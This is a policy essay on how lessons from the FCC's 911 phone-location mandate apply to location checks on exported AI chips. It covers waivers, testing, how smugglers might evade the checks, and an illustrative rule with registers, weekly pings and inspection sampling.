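Chips have an advantage over old phones because a firmware update could add delay-based checks to some models without replacing them. But the owner has to cooperate. A year after Nextel's GPS defect, only about half of its phones could report a location, despite the mailed repair kits. A company that rents out chips openly would probably install an update if Nvidia or Commerce insisted, but someone holding smuggled chips would not.

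New sales will reduce the share of old chips, just as ordinary purchases spread GPS phones. If the number of chips abroad doubled every year, those sold before the rule would make up one in eight after three years, even if nobody scrapped any. But the last holdouts would include the owners the rule is meant to find, whereas the last holdouts for phones were people who disliked changing handsets.

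Foreign chipmakers pose a problem that the FCC never had with phones. Every phone on an American carrier's network counted toward the carrier's quota, so foreign manufacturers could not escape the rule. A data center in Malaysia, however, can buy chips from a company outside the reach of American export law, and some buyers may do so if tracking is a nuisance. The worry is reasonable, and the June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year, but buyers are likely to care most about how well the chips perform. The low cost of delay-based checks also suggests that they would rarely decide a sale.

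### Tests and waivers

The FCC was slow to learn that someone other than the carrier has to check the results, and Commerce could be slow to test chips too. The June text requires Commerce to study how easily someone could tamper with each method and what tampering at scale would cost, but only in the second assessment, two years after the Act becomes law. By then companies would have been using their first mechanisms for a year.

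That order should be reversed. Several 911 location methods did well in a vendor's trial or forecast and badly in service. Nvidia would be in a stronger position than those vendors, because in Avellar and Grunewald's plan the chip makers both write the firmware and run the landmark servers. They would measure their own compliance while profiting from sales. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, partly because the agency is short of staff and money, but no accreditation system exists yet.

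The June text allows broader waivers than the FCC's. The FCC excused named carriers and asked each for a path to full compliance. Commerce could waive any requirement if chip mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to consult other departments first and give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

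The condition about foreign competition is hard to meet, and the notice will probably discourage casual use of waivers. But the text does not require a company to do anything in return for a waiver, or set a date for the waiver to end. The FCC's E-OTD waivers had a similar gap, since carriers did not have to prepare an alternative. A chip waiver could require audits for as long as pings are impractical and set a date for the next test.

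### Callers want to be found and smugglers do not

People who call 911 want the call center to know where they are, so they switch on the phone, make the call and often give the address themselves. Carriers sometimes chose cheap methods and flattering statistics, but they had no reason to report a false location for a caller. The system's errors came from signal echoes, buildings, missing towers and old phones. Engineers could measure these errors and expect them to stay much the same from month to month.

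A method that works in 95 percent of tests has a fair chance of locating a 911 caller, but a smuggler will study the conditions in the other 5 percent and operate there. Good results with honest customers are therefore little evidence that a method can locate smuggled chips. A proper test would give skilled people some chips, let them try to fake a location, and measure how much time and money they needed.

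A chip's failure to answer a location check may be the only sign that it was smuggled, whereas a 911 dispatcher who received no position could still ask the caller. The FCC's test guidelines left out calls that failed to connect, which did little harm because callers were not trying to hide. A rule for chips that left out failed checks in the same way would leave out the smuggled chips.

The 911 system also had little need to verify which device was responding. A location check on an AI chip would be worthless without authentication, because any computer in the right city could answer in the chip's place.

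This difference limits what the FCC's experience can show. It is fairly good evidence that a regulator can get an industry to deploy location technology within several years, including technology the industry first called unready, but almost no evidence that the technology would work against people trying to defeat it. Nuclear inspections and the faked servers in the Super Micro case are better guides to that.

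Location checks could still be worthwhile even if some smugglers can beat them. Copying thousands of keys, or staging a data center full of replicas, costs money and involves more people who might talk. A smuggler now may need only false paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald also argue that a method is useful if it makes evasion more expensive. They recommend using pings as a first check and sending inspectors where something looks wrong.

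### An illustrative outcome rule

The following invented example shows how a chip rule modeled on the FCC's might read. It is not a proposal from Congress or any of the researchers, and all its figures are assumptions.

*Each week, an exporter must verify that 95 percent of the chips it has sold abroad are within 1,000 kilometers of a trusted server. The system may wrongly fail no more than 1 percent of properly installed chips.*

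The distance limit is the easiest part of the rule to fix. A circle of 1,000 kilometers around a server in northern Vietnam includes much of southern China. The rule should instead require a reply fast enough to show that the chip is outside every restricted country. Data centers too close to a restricted country's border to meet that requirement would need inspections.

Measuring the share of all chips that reply lets an exporter average good sites with bad ones, a weakness that troubled 911 call centers for years. Suppose an exporter sells 100,000 chips to 50 data centers, 2,000 to each. Two of the sites are fronts, and all 4,000 of their chips go to China. Of the remaining 96,000 chips, 1 percent fail to reply for innocent reasons and 95,040 reply. The exporter reports 95.04 percent and passes.

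If each site has to reach 95 percent, the two fronts fail immediately. The call centers wanted this solution, and it was mostly enough for phones. But a smuggler can adapt by spreading the losses across more sites. A site with 2,000 chips can lose 80 and still pass, because 99 percent of the remaining 1,920 is just over the required 1,900. Fifty such sites could together lose the same 4,000 chips. A 5 percent tolerance allows for bad luck when errors are accidental, but here it lets smugglers take chips without failing the test. The rule should set no acceptable share of missing chips and should require someone to account for every chip that doesn't report.

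That makes the error rate important. If 1 percent of honest chips miss each weekly check, that is 1,000 of the 100,000 every week, far too many to investigate. If the failures were independent, only about ten chips would miss two checks in a row (0.01 × 0.01 × 100,000). The actual number would be higher, because a site that loses its connection takes all its chips offline together, and a broken chip stays broken. But an inspector can deal with one disconnected building more easily than with hundreds of scattered chips.

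The rule should count valid replies, because a quota for equipment would not help much. If Commerce required 95 percent of exported chips to contain the location firmware, an exporter could comply while the chips sat disconnected in China. Nextel's defective phones contained GPS receivers too.

A location rule for chips also has to define which chips count. U.S. Cellular did not know what phones some of its customers had, and a chip exporter might not know who owns its chips after two resales. An operator could also report smuggled chips as broken to take them off the list. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the exporter's customers would scrap around 450 of the 100,000 chips annually, so reporting 4,000 as broken would be conspicuous. Requiring customers to return broken chips would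 make false reports harder.

With these repairs, the rule becomes longer:

- **Coverage:** Commerce keeps a register of every exported chip and its approved site. A chip leaves the register only when its holder returns it or proves its destruction.
- **Location:** A valid reply is signed by the registered chip and arrives fast enough to exclude every restricted country.
- **Frequency:** Each chip replies once a week, and for the first time within 60 days of export.
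- **Missing chips:** If a chip misses two checks in a row, the holder has 14 days to restore contact, return the chip or show it to an inspector.
- **Error rate:** No more than 1 percent of properly installed chips fail a weekly check, measured at each site.
- **Attack tests:** Before approval and every year afterward, an independent team with physical access to the chips tries to fake their location. Commerce sets a minimum cost that a successful attack must exceed.

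A holder who removed a chip just after a successful check would have to explain its absence within four weeks, with up to two weeks for the missed checks and another two to respond. If a chip never reached its approved site, the first warning would come 60 days after export. Either process is much faster than reconstructing a sale from old invoices.

Even this version would miss a smuggler who had copied the keys. If 80 of a site's 2,000 chips were in China and small computers on the site answered for them, every weekly check would succeed. An inspector who tested one chip at random would have a 4 percent chance of hitting a fake. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to test n chips, where

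1 − 0.96ⁿ ≥ 0.9

which gives n = 57. The inspector would have to run the chips or compare their hardware fingerprints, since the replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly carried the right serial numbers.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper version of this check, in which BIS picks chips at random and the holder has 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This would suit the countries that smugglers use most, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake chip. So a location rule for chips would need a budget for staff even if the pings were automated. The register would list valuable equipment and its owners, so BIS would also have to protect it, because it could be misused as the carriers' location data was.
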